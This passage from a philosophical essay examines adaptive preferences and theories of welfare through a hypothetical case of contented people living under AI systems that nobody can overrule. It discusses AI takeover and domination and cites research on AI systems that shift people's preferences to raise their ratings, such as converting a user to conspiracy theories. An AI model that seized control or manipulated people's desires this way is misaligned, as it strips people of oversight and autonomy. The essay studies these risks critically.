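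Healthy people's low rating of life on dialysis seems to come largely from a mistaken forecast of misery. Someone who takes capabilities seriously might still prefer it to patients' own ratings because it reflects a loss that patients have stopped minding, but it may do so only by accident. It would also be a bad guide to whether a patient's life is worth saving. A better method would record separately that the patient feels nearly as well as other people and that she is tied to her treatment and can't easily travel.

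Himmler and colleagues tried to put a price on capability itself. They estimated how much income a person could lose and still be as satisfied as before, if her capability score rose by 0.1, and multiplied the result by ten to get the value of a year in full capability:

value = 10 × £27,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1 × 6.234 / 2.201))

Here £27,000 is the median household income in the sample, 6.234 is the effect of capability on satisfaction and 2.201 is the effect of log income. This gives capability a value of about £66,600, compared with about £30,800 for a year in full health by the same method. These values are sensitive to the effect of income, which is hard to estimate. A simpler estimate raises the value of capability to over £193,000.

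A deeper problem, which its authors acknowledge, is that the method values capabilities only through their effect on satisfaction, while many supporters of capabilities think they matter for more than that. If people adapted to a loss of capability so well that its effect on their satisfaction halved, from 6.234 to 3.117, the price would fall to about £35,700, even though they would still lack the same opportunities.

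### Who writes the list

Somebody has to decide which capabilities count, even if capabilities seem more objective than satisfaction. Nussbaum wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of the capabilities on her list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, Sen refuses to write a list because a philosopher's list would leave no role for democracy or for values people may adopt later. He wants the people concerned to decide through public debate and voting.

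People will probably disagree about how much each capability matters, but they may not need to agree on everything. The encyclopedia gives an example in which four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. They would all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. Sen would act on such agreements and accept that some lives can't be ranked, since he sees no reason to reject "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

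This vagueness may prevent the method from settling whether a loss of freedom makes someone's life worse. Suppose an old man moves into a care home, gaining two units of safety and losing one unit of control. If everyone thinks a unit of control is worth less than two units of safety, the move improves his life. If some people think it is worth one unit of safety and others think three, the method gives no answer. Many disputes about restricting people's freedom to protect them are probably of this kind.

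Adaptation can also distort a list of capabilities that people choose for themselves. Robeyns observes in LibreTexts that a group brought up to have low aspirations may omit capabilities it considers out of reach. A woman who believes college is not for her may also pass up a real chance to go. An assessor who looks only at her capability set would treat this as a free choice and see no problem.

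Writers who correct for adaptation risk paternalism. In *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, Pennington compares Sen with the "libertarian paternalists" who want governments to steer people away from fatty foods. He argues that both attribute the gap between what people choose and what is supposedly good for them to a defect in how people choose, and that both assume policy can correct that defect.

Sen partly answers this in the Tanner lectures. He separates a person's own evaluation of her life from her happiness, desires and choices, and argues that an outsider is paternalistic only if he overrides that evaluation. His argument works well for Vasanti, who always thought her husband's beatings were bad, but less well for Jayamma, who apparently saw nothing wrong with her treatment at the brick kiln. To count her unequal pay as a loss to her, Sen has to either ask what she would think after further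 reflection or appeal to other people's standards.

### Options that nobody wants

Sen argues that the value of a set of options depends on how good they are as well as how many there are. He is replying to the objection that unused options shouldn't be counted because most of them, like a tenth brand of washing powder, hardly improve anyone's life. When a government wipes out malaria, residents lose the "option" of living in a malarial area, but their capability still improves.

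But someone has to judge which options are good. If we ask the contented prisoner who runs the library, he may say that release is worthless to him, which would mean he loses nothing when the gate stays locked. His adaptation has reduced the value of his options as well as raising his satisfaction. If we ask other people instead, Pennington's complaint applies again.

Baber tries to avoid both answers by rebuilding Sen's approach from preferences alone, without a list of objective goods. On her account, a state of affairs is good for someone if it satisfies preferences they have or might easily have had. It is better still if it is "fruitful", meaning that it allows them to satisfy many further preferences of both kinds.

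This explains the fasting example. The man who is fasting could easily have wanted to eat, and he would then have eaten. The starving woman would go hungry whatever she preferred. The account also distinguishes the contented slave from the contented teacher in the wheelchair. The slave has what he wants, but he might easily have wanted to marry, move away or work for someone else, and he could not have done so. The teacher could have taken up law or the violin and done well. She could not have satisfied some nearby preferences, such as a wish to climb mountains, so Baber's account may still count paralysis as a loss, but a much smaller one than slavery.

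It is less clear why satisfying a preference that someone doesn't have should benefit her. One reason is that people change. The man under curfew may fall in love next year and want to go out in the evening, and then he would need an option he ignores now. If this were the whole explanation, an option would be valuable only in proportion to the chance that he will come to want it. Baber claims more, since she counts satisfying a merely possible preference as a benefit in itself.

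Baber also has to specify which preferences count as nearby. A shopper could easily have preferred another washing powder, so trivial options will count unless she weights preferences by how much they would matter to the person. A harder case is someone whose upbringing has made the wish for freedom very remote. The prisoner wanted to leave for years, so that wish is still close to him. A slave born on the estate, who has never met a free person of his own class, might need a completely different life before he could want to leave. If nearness depends on his actual psychology, freedom counts for less the more thoroughly his upbringing has shaped him. Baber could instead measure nearness by what people in general come to want when they have the chance, but her account would then start to resemble Nussbaum's list.

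## Whether contented people under custodial AI rule would be well off

Suppose that AI systems govern the whole world. They write the laws and run the economy, the hospitals and the police. They ask people what they want and usually provide it, but nobody can overrule them, replace them or leave their rule. Elena, who is 55, works three days a week as a potter. She is healthy, has close friends and sees her grown-up children every Sunday. She rates her life at 8 out of 10 and is in a good mood most of the day. She was 30 when the systems took over, and she minded a great deal for the first few years but no longer does. She knows how the arrangement works, and the systems have not tampered with her desires.

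### Whether the human evidence applies

The studies of disability and prison give some reason to think that people could become as content as Elena. But the people in those studies lived among others who still had the abilities or freedom they had lost. If people judge their lives partly by comparison, Elena should find her loss easier to accept, because nobody else has any power either. However, people who still have their abilities or freedom also help those who don't, by building ramps, campaigning for better prisons and writing letters, and nobody would be in a position to help Elena in this way.

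Elena's loss of freedom also differs from that of paralysed people and prisoners. Paralysis restricts what a person can do all day, and prisoners follow orders from morning to night, but Elena still decides how to spend her time. She has lost her share in deciding how everyone lives together. In a large democracy that share was one vote among millions, so many people might hardly notice losing it. Their satisfaction would then stay high without any adaptation, as it did for many people with mild disabilities in Ta's survey. If the systems gave a lot of orders, the English prisoners would be a better guide, and even those who had served longest still minded following other people's rules.

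People born after the takeover would have no earlier wellbeing score to return to. The closest evidence comes from people born with a mobility disability, who were more satisfied than those who acquired one, and from the village women in Andhra Pradesh, who asked for clean water only after a government programme reached them. No such programme would reach Elena's grandchildren, who could learn about self-government only from old books and old people.

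So widespread contentment under AI rule is believable, especially in later generations, but no study comes close to showing that it would happen. The remaining question is how well off these contented people would be if it did.

### Hedonism and life satisfaction

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, describes hedonism about welfare as the view that someone's life is going well just when he experiences it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. By this standard, Elena is doing as well as an equally happy citizen of a democracy. She may be doing better if the systems' medicine gives her 20 more pleasant years than she would have had in freedom. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity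 and how long it lasts, and a hedonist would count all of those years as a gain.

This way of counting ranks a long enough life of faint pleasure above a fulfilling human life. In the encyclopedia's example, the choice is between 80 years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure for as long as the reader likes. Suppose the human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.01. The human total is 8,000, and the oyster passes it after 800,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life. The same arithmetic would let a guardian make up for any loss of freedom by adding enough safe, mildly pleasant years to Elena's life.

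John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge between them. Elena is a competent judge of self-government because she lived with it until she was 30. She could say whether taking part in politics gave her a pleasure that pottery does not, but her grandchildren could not. Mill's critics reply that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, then something other than pleasure makes it better, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

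The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give a person whatever experiences she values most, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she is plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) notes that hedonists have to say the machine would make a person's life go better. It suggests that readers imagine being the last person alive, so that moral duties don't affect their answer.

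A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so they benefit from believing that reality matters, whether or not it does. Even if this reply fails, the experience machine is a weaker objection to the hedonist's verdict on Elena than to hedonism in general, because her pots and friends are real and she knows who governs her. Someone who rejects hedonism because of the machine still needs a separate reason to think that Elena is missing something.

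The contented slave is a closer comparison, and many people feel sure that his life is not going well. In *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, Petersen (2008) suggests that this feeling may be unreliable because a happy slave's life is hard to imagine. Readers tend to picture whips and hunger even when a philosopher tells them to leave these out. They may likewise picture a tyrant or a grey housing block when they consider Elena's life.

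On a life satisfaction theory, Elena is well off because she judges that her life is going well. The main difficulty is that her judgement depends on the standard she uses. If satisfaction itself is what matters, she could improve her life just by lowering that standard, even if she felt no better. A government could then help its citizens as much by persuading them to expect less as by improving their conditions.

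### Getting what one wants

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) begins with the simplest desire theory, on which people are better off when they get what they want and worse off when they don't. Stronger desires count for more. Elena wants her family, her work and her health, and she has them. If she still had a faint wish to vote, leaving it unfulfilled would make her only slightly worse off.

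Heathwood, who is sympathetic to desire theories, admits that they may be unable to explain what is unfortunate about adapted preferences, since a person who has adapted gets what he wants. A desire theorist could try to explain it by counting the desires Elena used to have. At 30 she may have wanted, more than anything, to live in a country that governed itself. But Heathwood discusses a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday and loses the desire as the day approaches. Making him jump would not benefit him. Still, people do try to respect the wishes of the dead about their funerals, perhaps because these wishes, unlike the wish to skydive, do not depend on the person's continuing to have them.

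Elena's wish for self-government could be of either kind. If she wanted it only for as long as she cared about politics, the wish lapsed when she stopped caring. If she saw it as an ideal and hoped it would outlast any weakening of her own resolve, AI rule still frustrates her wish. Dorsey has proposed that fulfilling a past desire benefits the person when she had it. On that view, AI rule would have harmed Elena at 30, even though she is content at 55. This is an ingenious way to account for her loss, but it doesn't apply to her grandchildren, who never had the wish.

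Many desire theorists count only informed desires, those a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts, apart from facts about what is good. The encyclopedia illustrates why with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and can either stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives are like, although he might have done better outside. Elena knows both ways of living, but her grandchildren are in much the same position as the monk.

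An informed Elena might or might not want political power. If she had been a keen local councillor, she would probably want it back, while a potter who always found meetings tedious might be glad to be rid of them. Full information also need not give people admirable desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant person whose main aim is to count blades of grass, and some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for that person if they really are informed.

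Giving people what they would want if they were different may also fail to benefit them. In James Griffin's example, he might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but he hasn't, so giving him some now does him no good. Likewise, putting one of Elena's grandchildren in charge of a ministry might only make him anxious, even if a better-informed version of him would enjoy it. The encyclopedia therefore argues that a true desire theory counts only desires that a person actually has. On that version, the grandchildren's lack of power frustrates none of their desires, however much they would want power if they understood it.

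The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something like an informed desire theory for the whole species. In 2004 he described the wishes that humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they hoped to be. Some people think those wishes would rule out any AI guardian, even one that tried to act on them. They argue that people generally try to control their surroundings, by surviving, gathering resources, using them efficiently and finding new ways to do all this. If so, a clear-thinking humanity would refuse to give up control, and even a bloodless, well-meant takeover would go against its wishes.

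Those four aims are useful for almost any goal, which weakens the argument because it suggests that people may want control mainly as a means. Heathwood describes a skier who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a trip planned. If she cancels the trip and it snows anyway, getting what she wanted does her no good. Similarly, if Elena wanted power only to keep her children safe, and the systems keep them safe, she has not lost anything she wanted for its own sake. To show that she has, the critic needs evidence that people value control itself. The prisoners who kept resenting rules are some evidence of this, although the rules also stopped them from getting other things they wanted.

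### Sumner's authentic happiness

In a later book, *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner tried to keep what is attractive about hedonism without accepting every report of contentment as proof of welfare. He held that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning that a person finds her life satisfying and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

Sumner supports the information requirement with the case of a deceived businessman who thinks that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, and his partner is stealing from the firm. According to Petersen, Sumner considers a person well informed when no further information would make her judge her life differently. Elena meets this condition, because she already knows the most important fact about her situation.

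The autonomy condition is meant for people such as the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, whose satisfaction we hesitate to accept. Sumner thinks their problem may be that they never had a chance to form their own values, more than that their values are mistaken. Petersen takes the condition to mean that satisfaction doesn't count if it results from coercion, indoctrination, exploitation or something similar.

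It isn't clear whether Elena meets this condition. Nobody has indoctrinated or exploited her, but she came to accept the arrangement after finding that she couldn't change it, and Sumner did not fully explain what autonomy requires. The tests for defective preferences discussed earlier would also give conflicting results in her case. If she thought hard about what she had lost and decided that she could live well without it, her satisfaction seems to be her own, and on the most natural reading of Sumner she is well off, although she is powerless.

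Petersen finds the information condition hard to accept. He imagines a man who holds a gun to your head, counts to ten, and then walks away. You have never felt worse, but the gun was a toy, and you would not have been afraid if you had known. Because your misery rested on a false belief, Sumner's theory seems to imply that you were not badly off during those ten seconds. By the same reasoning, a man under AI rule who wrongly thought the systems planned to kill him could be terrified for years without being badly off, which is hard to believe. Sumner could perhaps require information only for happiness and count all suffering as making a person worse off, but he would have to explain why the two should be treated differently.

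Petersen also points out that people may revise their judgement more than once. Suppose Elena decides at 60 that she wasted her years as a contented subject, and at 70 that they were good years after all. If she was equally well informed both times, Sumner's theory doesn't settle which judgement to believe. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's definition of authenticity makes his theory extremely subjective. On such a theory, very little can count against Elena's judgement if she stands by her contentment.

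### Objective lists and capabilities

An objective list theorist can accept that Elena is content and still think she is missing something. If the list contains only pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, she does well on every item. If it also contains autonomy, how well she does depends on what autonomy includes. The encyclopedia describes it as living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Elena does this when she chooses her work and friends, so on that description she has a good deal of autonomy and lacks only a say in the laws.

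Nussbaum's list includes having a say in how one is governed as a capability in its own right, and Elena doesn't have it. If every capability has its own threshold, better healthcare can't make up for that. Sen's approach leaves more room for balancing one capability against another. Elena's capability set is large, because she could have been a gardener or a teacher instead of a potter. But a list of what she can do today wouldn't show that she keeps these options only as long as the AI systems allow them.

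Critics usually object that such lists are elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. The philosopher Peter Railton put this worry as a general principle, that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It does seem odd to tell Elena that she has too little political power if she would find no use for it. One compromise is a hybrid theory, on which the things on the list benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. But on that theory, the criticism of AI rule no longer applies to anyone who has completely stopped wanting power.

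Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, offers list theorists a better defence. Sumner argued that a theory of welfare must not rank some kinds of life as richer than others. Kraut rejects this rule but agrees with Sumner that many kinds of life are good for people. By the same reasoning, someone could think a life with a share in self-government is richer than Elena's and still think hers is good.

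In *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance*, Scaltsas follows Aristotle in arguing that people's wellbeing is made up of actions they choose, so a life that somebody else has chosen can't amount to wellbeing. He thinks that under AI government, the AI will decide what is good for each person and the person will carry out its decisions. In return, a well-designed AI could give everyone healthcare, education, work and housing. Scaltsas calls this "social prosperity" and asks whether anyone could justify giving up wellbeing for it.

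Scaltsas's distinction is useful, but it applies less clearly to Elena than to the people he describes. The AI in his account chooses for each person, whereas Elena chose pottery herself. She has prosperity and most of what Scaltsas thinks prosperity lacks. His conclusion also follows largely from how he defines wellbeing. A hedonist could agree that people under AI rule would have no choice and still call their happiness wellbeing, so Scaltsas and the hedonist would need another argument to settle whether choice is good for people.

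### Changing the case

The theories disagree more about Elena if we change the facts. In the first variation, the systems deceive people into thinking that an elected human council is in charge. In the second, Elena still minded for years, until the systems removed her wish for power without asking her. In the third, she was born after the takeover. In the fourth, she and most other people would vote to keep the arrangement. The table compares each variation with the original case.

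| Theory | Elena as first described | Deceived | Desires altered | Born into it | Would vote to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Well off | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Life satisfaction | Well off | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Actual desires | Well off | Worse off, if she wants people to govern themselves | No worse off | No change | No change |
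| Informed desires | Depends on what she would want | Worse off, if she would want real self-government | Possibly still well off | Harder to tell, as with the monk | Some support, if she knows the alternatives |
| Authentic happiness | Well off, if her values are her own | Not well off, if the truth would change her judgement | Not well off | Depends on her upbringing | Some support, if she is informed and autonomous |
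| Objective list that includes political control | Well off in most respects, but lacks control | Also lacks important knowledge | Also loses autonomy | No change | No change, unless the vote is binding |

When people are deceived, theories that base wellbeing on how life feels have different implications from theories that base it on how life actually is. On most desire theories, a desire is fulfilled only if the desired thing happens, so if Elena wants a human council and wrongly believes that she has one, she is worse off without knowing it. These theories may count too many desires. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and hoping that he would recover. Years later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it, and it is hard to see how the recovery makes Parfit's life better. Some desire theorists therefore count a desire only if the person is aware of its fulfilment. But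 if Elena can't benefit from something she is unaware of, it is hard to see how it can harm her, and the secret end of human government would then leave her no worse off.

On Sumner's theory, how the deception affects Elena's wellbeing depends on what she would say if she found out. She might say that her life was a sham, or that they lied to her but she had a good life anyway, and Sumner thinks neither answer is more correct than the other. Petersen adds that many people would be less certain about the deceived businessman if he had said in advance that he didn't want to know. Some of Elena's neighbours might also say that they don't want to know the truth about their council.

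The simple desire theory is least plausible when people's desires can be altered. If Elena had a strong wish for power and the systems deleted it, she would have one fewer frustrated desire, and on this theory her life would be better. The systems could improve it further by giving her new desires and fulfilling them. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people crave another dose every morning, with free supplies for life. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, everyone should take it. Parfit concluded that we should look instead at what people want for their lives as a whole. But systems that can implant a craving could also implant a wish to lead the life they provide.

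Informed desire theories don't reliably correct for the alteration either, because giving Elena the facts need not restore a wish that the systems removed by means other than withholding facts. Even the hedonist's answer depends on what pleasure is. Sumner distinguishes two accounts that the classical utilitarians gave. The first holds that all pleasures share a pleasant feeling, and the second that they may have nothing in common except that people like them or want them to continue. If the systems changed Elena so that she liked an afternoon of staring at a wall, the second account would count the afternoon as a pleasure even if it felt the same as before the change.

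Sumner's theory deals best with this case, because Elena's satisfaction results from something done to her and not from values she formed herself. Not all such changes are harmful, however. A depressed patient may ask a doctor for a drug that will change what she wants. Unlike Elena, she has agreed to the change and can stop taking the drug. The next section discusses evidence that AI systems can influence what people prefer.

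Being born under AI rule matters mainly on theories that judge wellbeing by where a person's values came from or what she would want with wider experience. On Sumner's theory, being brought up to accept the arrangement can't by itself discredit her contentment, because every child learns values from somebody. It would matter more whether her school taught the case against AI rule honestly and let her argue for it.

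If a vote on whether to keep the arrangement is binding, people can end it, so they are not living under custodial AI rule. If the systems may ignore the result, the vote is only an opinion poll. A majority for staying would show that most people prefer the arrangement, which counts towards their welfare on a desire theory, but it would not give them any power. It would also show little about the welfare of the minority. If 90% voted to stay, the other 10% would be living under a rule they rejected, and they might be much worse off than Elena.

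### Whether a kind AI leaves people unfree

Sparrow's objection to AI rule concerns freedom more than happiness. He relies on Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

1. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.
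2. Power to interfere is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them. In practice, they must be able to contest its decisions effectively.
3. People could not effectively contest the decisions of a superintelligent AI, because it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.
4. So such an AI would dominate people, even if it were kind and never harmed them.
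5. People whom another agent dominates are not free.
6. So people living under a kind AI would not be free.

Some people would reject the argument because they understand freedom as what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, which means people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want. By that standard, Elena is fairly free. Sparrow thinks this idea leaves out inequalities of power. A wife whose husband lets her work, but could stop her whenever he liked, is less free than one whose husband has no such power, even if both go to work every morning. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on anything special about AI.

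It is less clear that an AI would dominate people if designers could ensure that it never wanted to act against them or to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that people would still be subject to the AI's whims, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a system with them would be a genuine agent. Fixing an AI's motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to be slightly wrong.

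Sparrow's conclusion is reasonable for any AI that people might actually face, although his answer treats a possibility that will never come about as a threat to freedom. One can object that people are not at the mercy of an AI's whims if it could never come to want a particular thing, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it couldn't.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) offers three terms that help describe what Elena has lost. "Domination" is one agent's illegitimate power over another. A basketball coach, by contrast, has power over his players without disempowering them, because they agree to it and it serves them. "Incapacitation" is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, and "disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The systems have disenfranchised Elena along with everyone else, and if Sparrow is right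 they dominate her, but they have not incapacitated her unless a flourishing life requires a share in government.

Bales agrees that AI systems would plausibly dominate people if they became capable and powerful enough, in the sense of having power over them, whether or not they used it. He mentions a possible exception in which a group of AI systems sets up institutions to restrain its own members, much as courts restrain ministers. This might protect people from a single system that turned against them, but they would still depend on the goodwill of the group as a whole. He mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control would be different from a democracy's.

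### From unfreedom to a loss of welfare

Sparrow's argument concludes that Elena is unfree. To show that she is also worse off, it needs a further premise, that being unfree makes a life go worse for the person living it. There are three ways to support this premise.

One concern is that domination feels bad. Sparrow expects that people would try to please a powerful AI, much as pets try to please their owners, and that they might live in fear of losing its favour. They would also find it harder to make plans if they had to worry about its reaction. Every theory of welfare can count these harms. But the harms depend on how people respond to the AI. Elena isn't afraid and makes plans without difficulty.

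Pettit's "eyeball test" has a similar limitation. The test is that citizens of a free society can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow says that it shows whether people feel dominated, and that it also shows whether they are dominated if they have an accurate sense of their relationships. Elena doesn't feel dominated, so either she isn't or her sense of her relationships is inaccurate, and the test can't settle which. She can also look every other human being in the eye, since none of them has power over her. In a human dictatorship, there are always people at the top who can humiliate those below, but under AI rule nobody need be humiliated by another person.

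The risk of betrayal or error is a better reason. If the systems' goodwill had a 1% chance of failing in any year, the chance of a failure within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Elena's prospects could then be poor even though her present life is good, and a hedonist should care about this as much as anyone. But democracies also collapse or go to war, so the comparison depends on which risk is greater. Democracies can at least correct some of their mistakes by removing the people who made them, while people under AI rule could not remove the systems.

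Domination may still be bad for people in itself. Suppose people in two towns lead identical and equally safe lives under AI systems, but only the first town's residents can switch the systems off, which they never want to do. The first town is freer, so a list theorist who values freedom will say that its residents are better off. A hedonist will say that the residents of both towns are equally well off. Any difference in welfare seems small compared with the difference between a healthy life and a sick one. Most of what is wrong in the second town seems to be that its residents lack a standing they are entitled to, which can matter a great deal without making them much worse off.

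So on most theories Elena is fairly well off, though not free. Someone can object strongly to her situation without claiming that she is secretly miserable or doesn't understand her own life. The case against ruling people without their consent, like the case against slavery, does not depend on proving that they are all unhappy.

### A pet's life and the alternatives

Some contributors to online discussions about AI argue that being a happy, well-kept pet is better than being dead, and that many people today do not live by their own strength but still have lives worth living. One suggestion is that people might take to such a life because most of them grew up with parents who had power over them and looked after them.

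The comparison with death is convincing. On every theory considered here, Elena's life is well worth living, and it would be strange to prefer human extinction to it. The remark about strength is also correct, because people who depend on carers or pensions can live very well. But the people they depend on usually answer to courts, voters or other relatives. The comparison with parents leaves out that most parents try to raise their children to look after themselves.

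A life can be better than death without being a good one to choose. Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks we should regard this as a "threat rather than promise". If people can avoid building a superintelligence, they have a third option, which is to stay alive and keep their power. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

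The defenders reply that the decision to stop should depend on the danger of extinction, not on a distaste for being a pet. A lower risk of extinction would already be a good reason for an international ban on superintelligence, and dislike of dependence would be a poor reason for a ban that raised that risk. They are right that survival should weigh most. But freedom would still matter if stopping and continuing were about equally safe, and it might justify accepting somewhat less comfort.

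Scaltsas asks whether people will get to decide democratically between prosperity and wellbeing. A fair vote would be much better than a takeover, but unlike in an ordinary election, the winners could not change their minds four years later. They would also be deciding for people not yet born. Elena's grandchildren might well be content with the result, but they would have had no part in choosing it and could not reverse it.

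## Measuring welfare when the ruler can shape the answers

Elena is content, knows who governs her and has kept her own desires, because the example stipulates all three. Someone assessing a real population under AI rule would have to find these things out. Suppose that people's average life satisfaction was 6 out of 10 when the systems took over and is 8 twenty years later. The systems could have raised it in at least four ways:

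1. They improved people's lives, so that fewer people are ill, poor or lonely.
2. They lowered people's expectations, for example by dropping self-government from school lessons and the news.
3. They changed people's desires, through upbringing, persuasion or drugs, so that people want what the systems already provide.
4. They influenced the answers. They might write the questions, choose who answers them or make people afraid to complain.

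The average would be 8 in every case, and the real explanation would probably be a mixture.

Prison researchers have some of the same problems, since a prisoner may worry that a guard will read his questionnaire. But they come from outside the prison, and they can compare prisoners with free people and question the same prisoners again after release. A prison governor also has few ways to change what a prisoner wants. If AI systems ruled the whole world, there would be no outside researchers, no free people for comparison and no release. The same systems might also teach the children, treat the sick and write the news, which would give them more ways to change what people want.

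This can happen without malice. If designers tell a system to raise reported satisfaction, and lowering people's expectations is easier than curing their arthritis, a system that follows its instructions well will lower their expectations.

### Answers under political pressure

In authoritarian states, people may fear that the police will hear about any criticism they make in a survey. Political scientists sometimes use a list experiment to reduce this fear. They divide respondents at random into two groups and give one group a list of, say, four harmless statements. The other group gets the same four and a sensitive one. Respondents reveal only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to a particular opinion. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

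Suppose the sensitive statement is "I would remove the AI systems if I could", and each group has 1,000 members. People given the short list agree with 2.1 statements on average, and people given the long list agree with 2.4, so about 30% would remove the systems. If only 10% say so when an interviewer asks directly, about 20% are hiding their view. These estimates are rough, because even with groups this large, chance could easily move the 30% by nine points in either direction.

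Researchers who ran list experiments in Russia and China have generally found less support for the leadership than direct questions suggest, though the gap has varied widely between studies. Some of the gap may come from the method, because people may count less carefully when the list is longer. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement, since her total reveals all her answers.

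Under AI rule, a list experiment could help show whether people were hiding their discontent. It could not detect lowered expectations or altered desires, because people affected in those ways would be answering sincerely. The method also hides a person's opinion only from whoever reads the survey. A system with access to everyone's messages would not need a survey to find out who was unhappy, and people who knew this would have little reason to be franker in a list experiment than in answer to a direct question.

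A ruler could also influence answers without frightening anyone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, instead of reporting one they already had. In a well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were the same. The order of questions also affects answers. A ruler that wrote the questionnaire could begin with ten questions about how safe people feel, which might raise the satisfaction scores that followed without anyone lying.

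### An AI that changes how people judge it

In the usual mathematical model of a learning AI, the system takes an action, the world changes, and the system receives a reward, which is a number for how good the result was. It learns to collect the largest total reward. The rule that sets the rewards stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this last assumption. They write the reward as

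R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the state of the world before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and θ is the state of mind of the person judging, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore earn a different reward tomorrow, and the AI has some control over which.

In one of their examples, an AI decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for n steps scores

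−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

The total is zero after two steps and positive after three. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him. Bob will then sincerely approve of what it shows him, so a list experiment would find no hidden discontent.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such an AI. The objectives differ mainly in which version of a person's preferences counts.

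| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Bob's first objection doesn't count at all, so converting him is even more attractive |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one even after he changes his mind |
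| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have come to hold without the AI | The AI gives up on helping people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | There may be almost nothing the AI can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | The AI may choose clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
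| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose the wrong version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Going by people's original preferences can make them miserable, though it may seem the safest choice because the AI then gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition coaxes him into a poet's life and keeps him there, although he now hates it. Similarly, a guardian that always followed the wishes people had at the takeover would have to ignore anything their grandchildren learned.

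Carroll and colleagues analyze a simplified case with two states of mind and no way back to the first. They prove that if people would give higher average ratings after the change than they ever could before it, an AI that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people now rate their lives at 7 each year and would rate them at 8 if altered, and that altering them subtracts 10 points once. An AI that plans for five years would leave them alone, and one that plans for fifty years would alter them. A ruler that expects to govern for centuries would have plenty of time to make up the lost points.

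The mathematics doesn't determine whether a change is bad for people. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same structure. A newly paralysed man might hate his first wheelchair basketball session as much as Bob hates his first conspiracy theory, but come to love the game. We can approve of the coach but not of Bob's AI only if we have a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate. Philosophers disagree about that as much as they do about adaptive preferences.

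The examples are deliberately simple. They show that each objective can fail or leave the AI with nothing to do, but not how often this would happen with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows people's preferences and how its actions change them. In practice it would have to learn both, which makes the problem harder.

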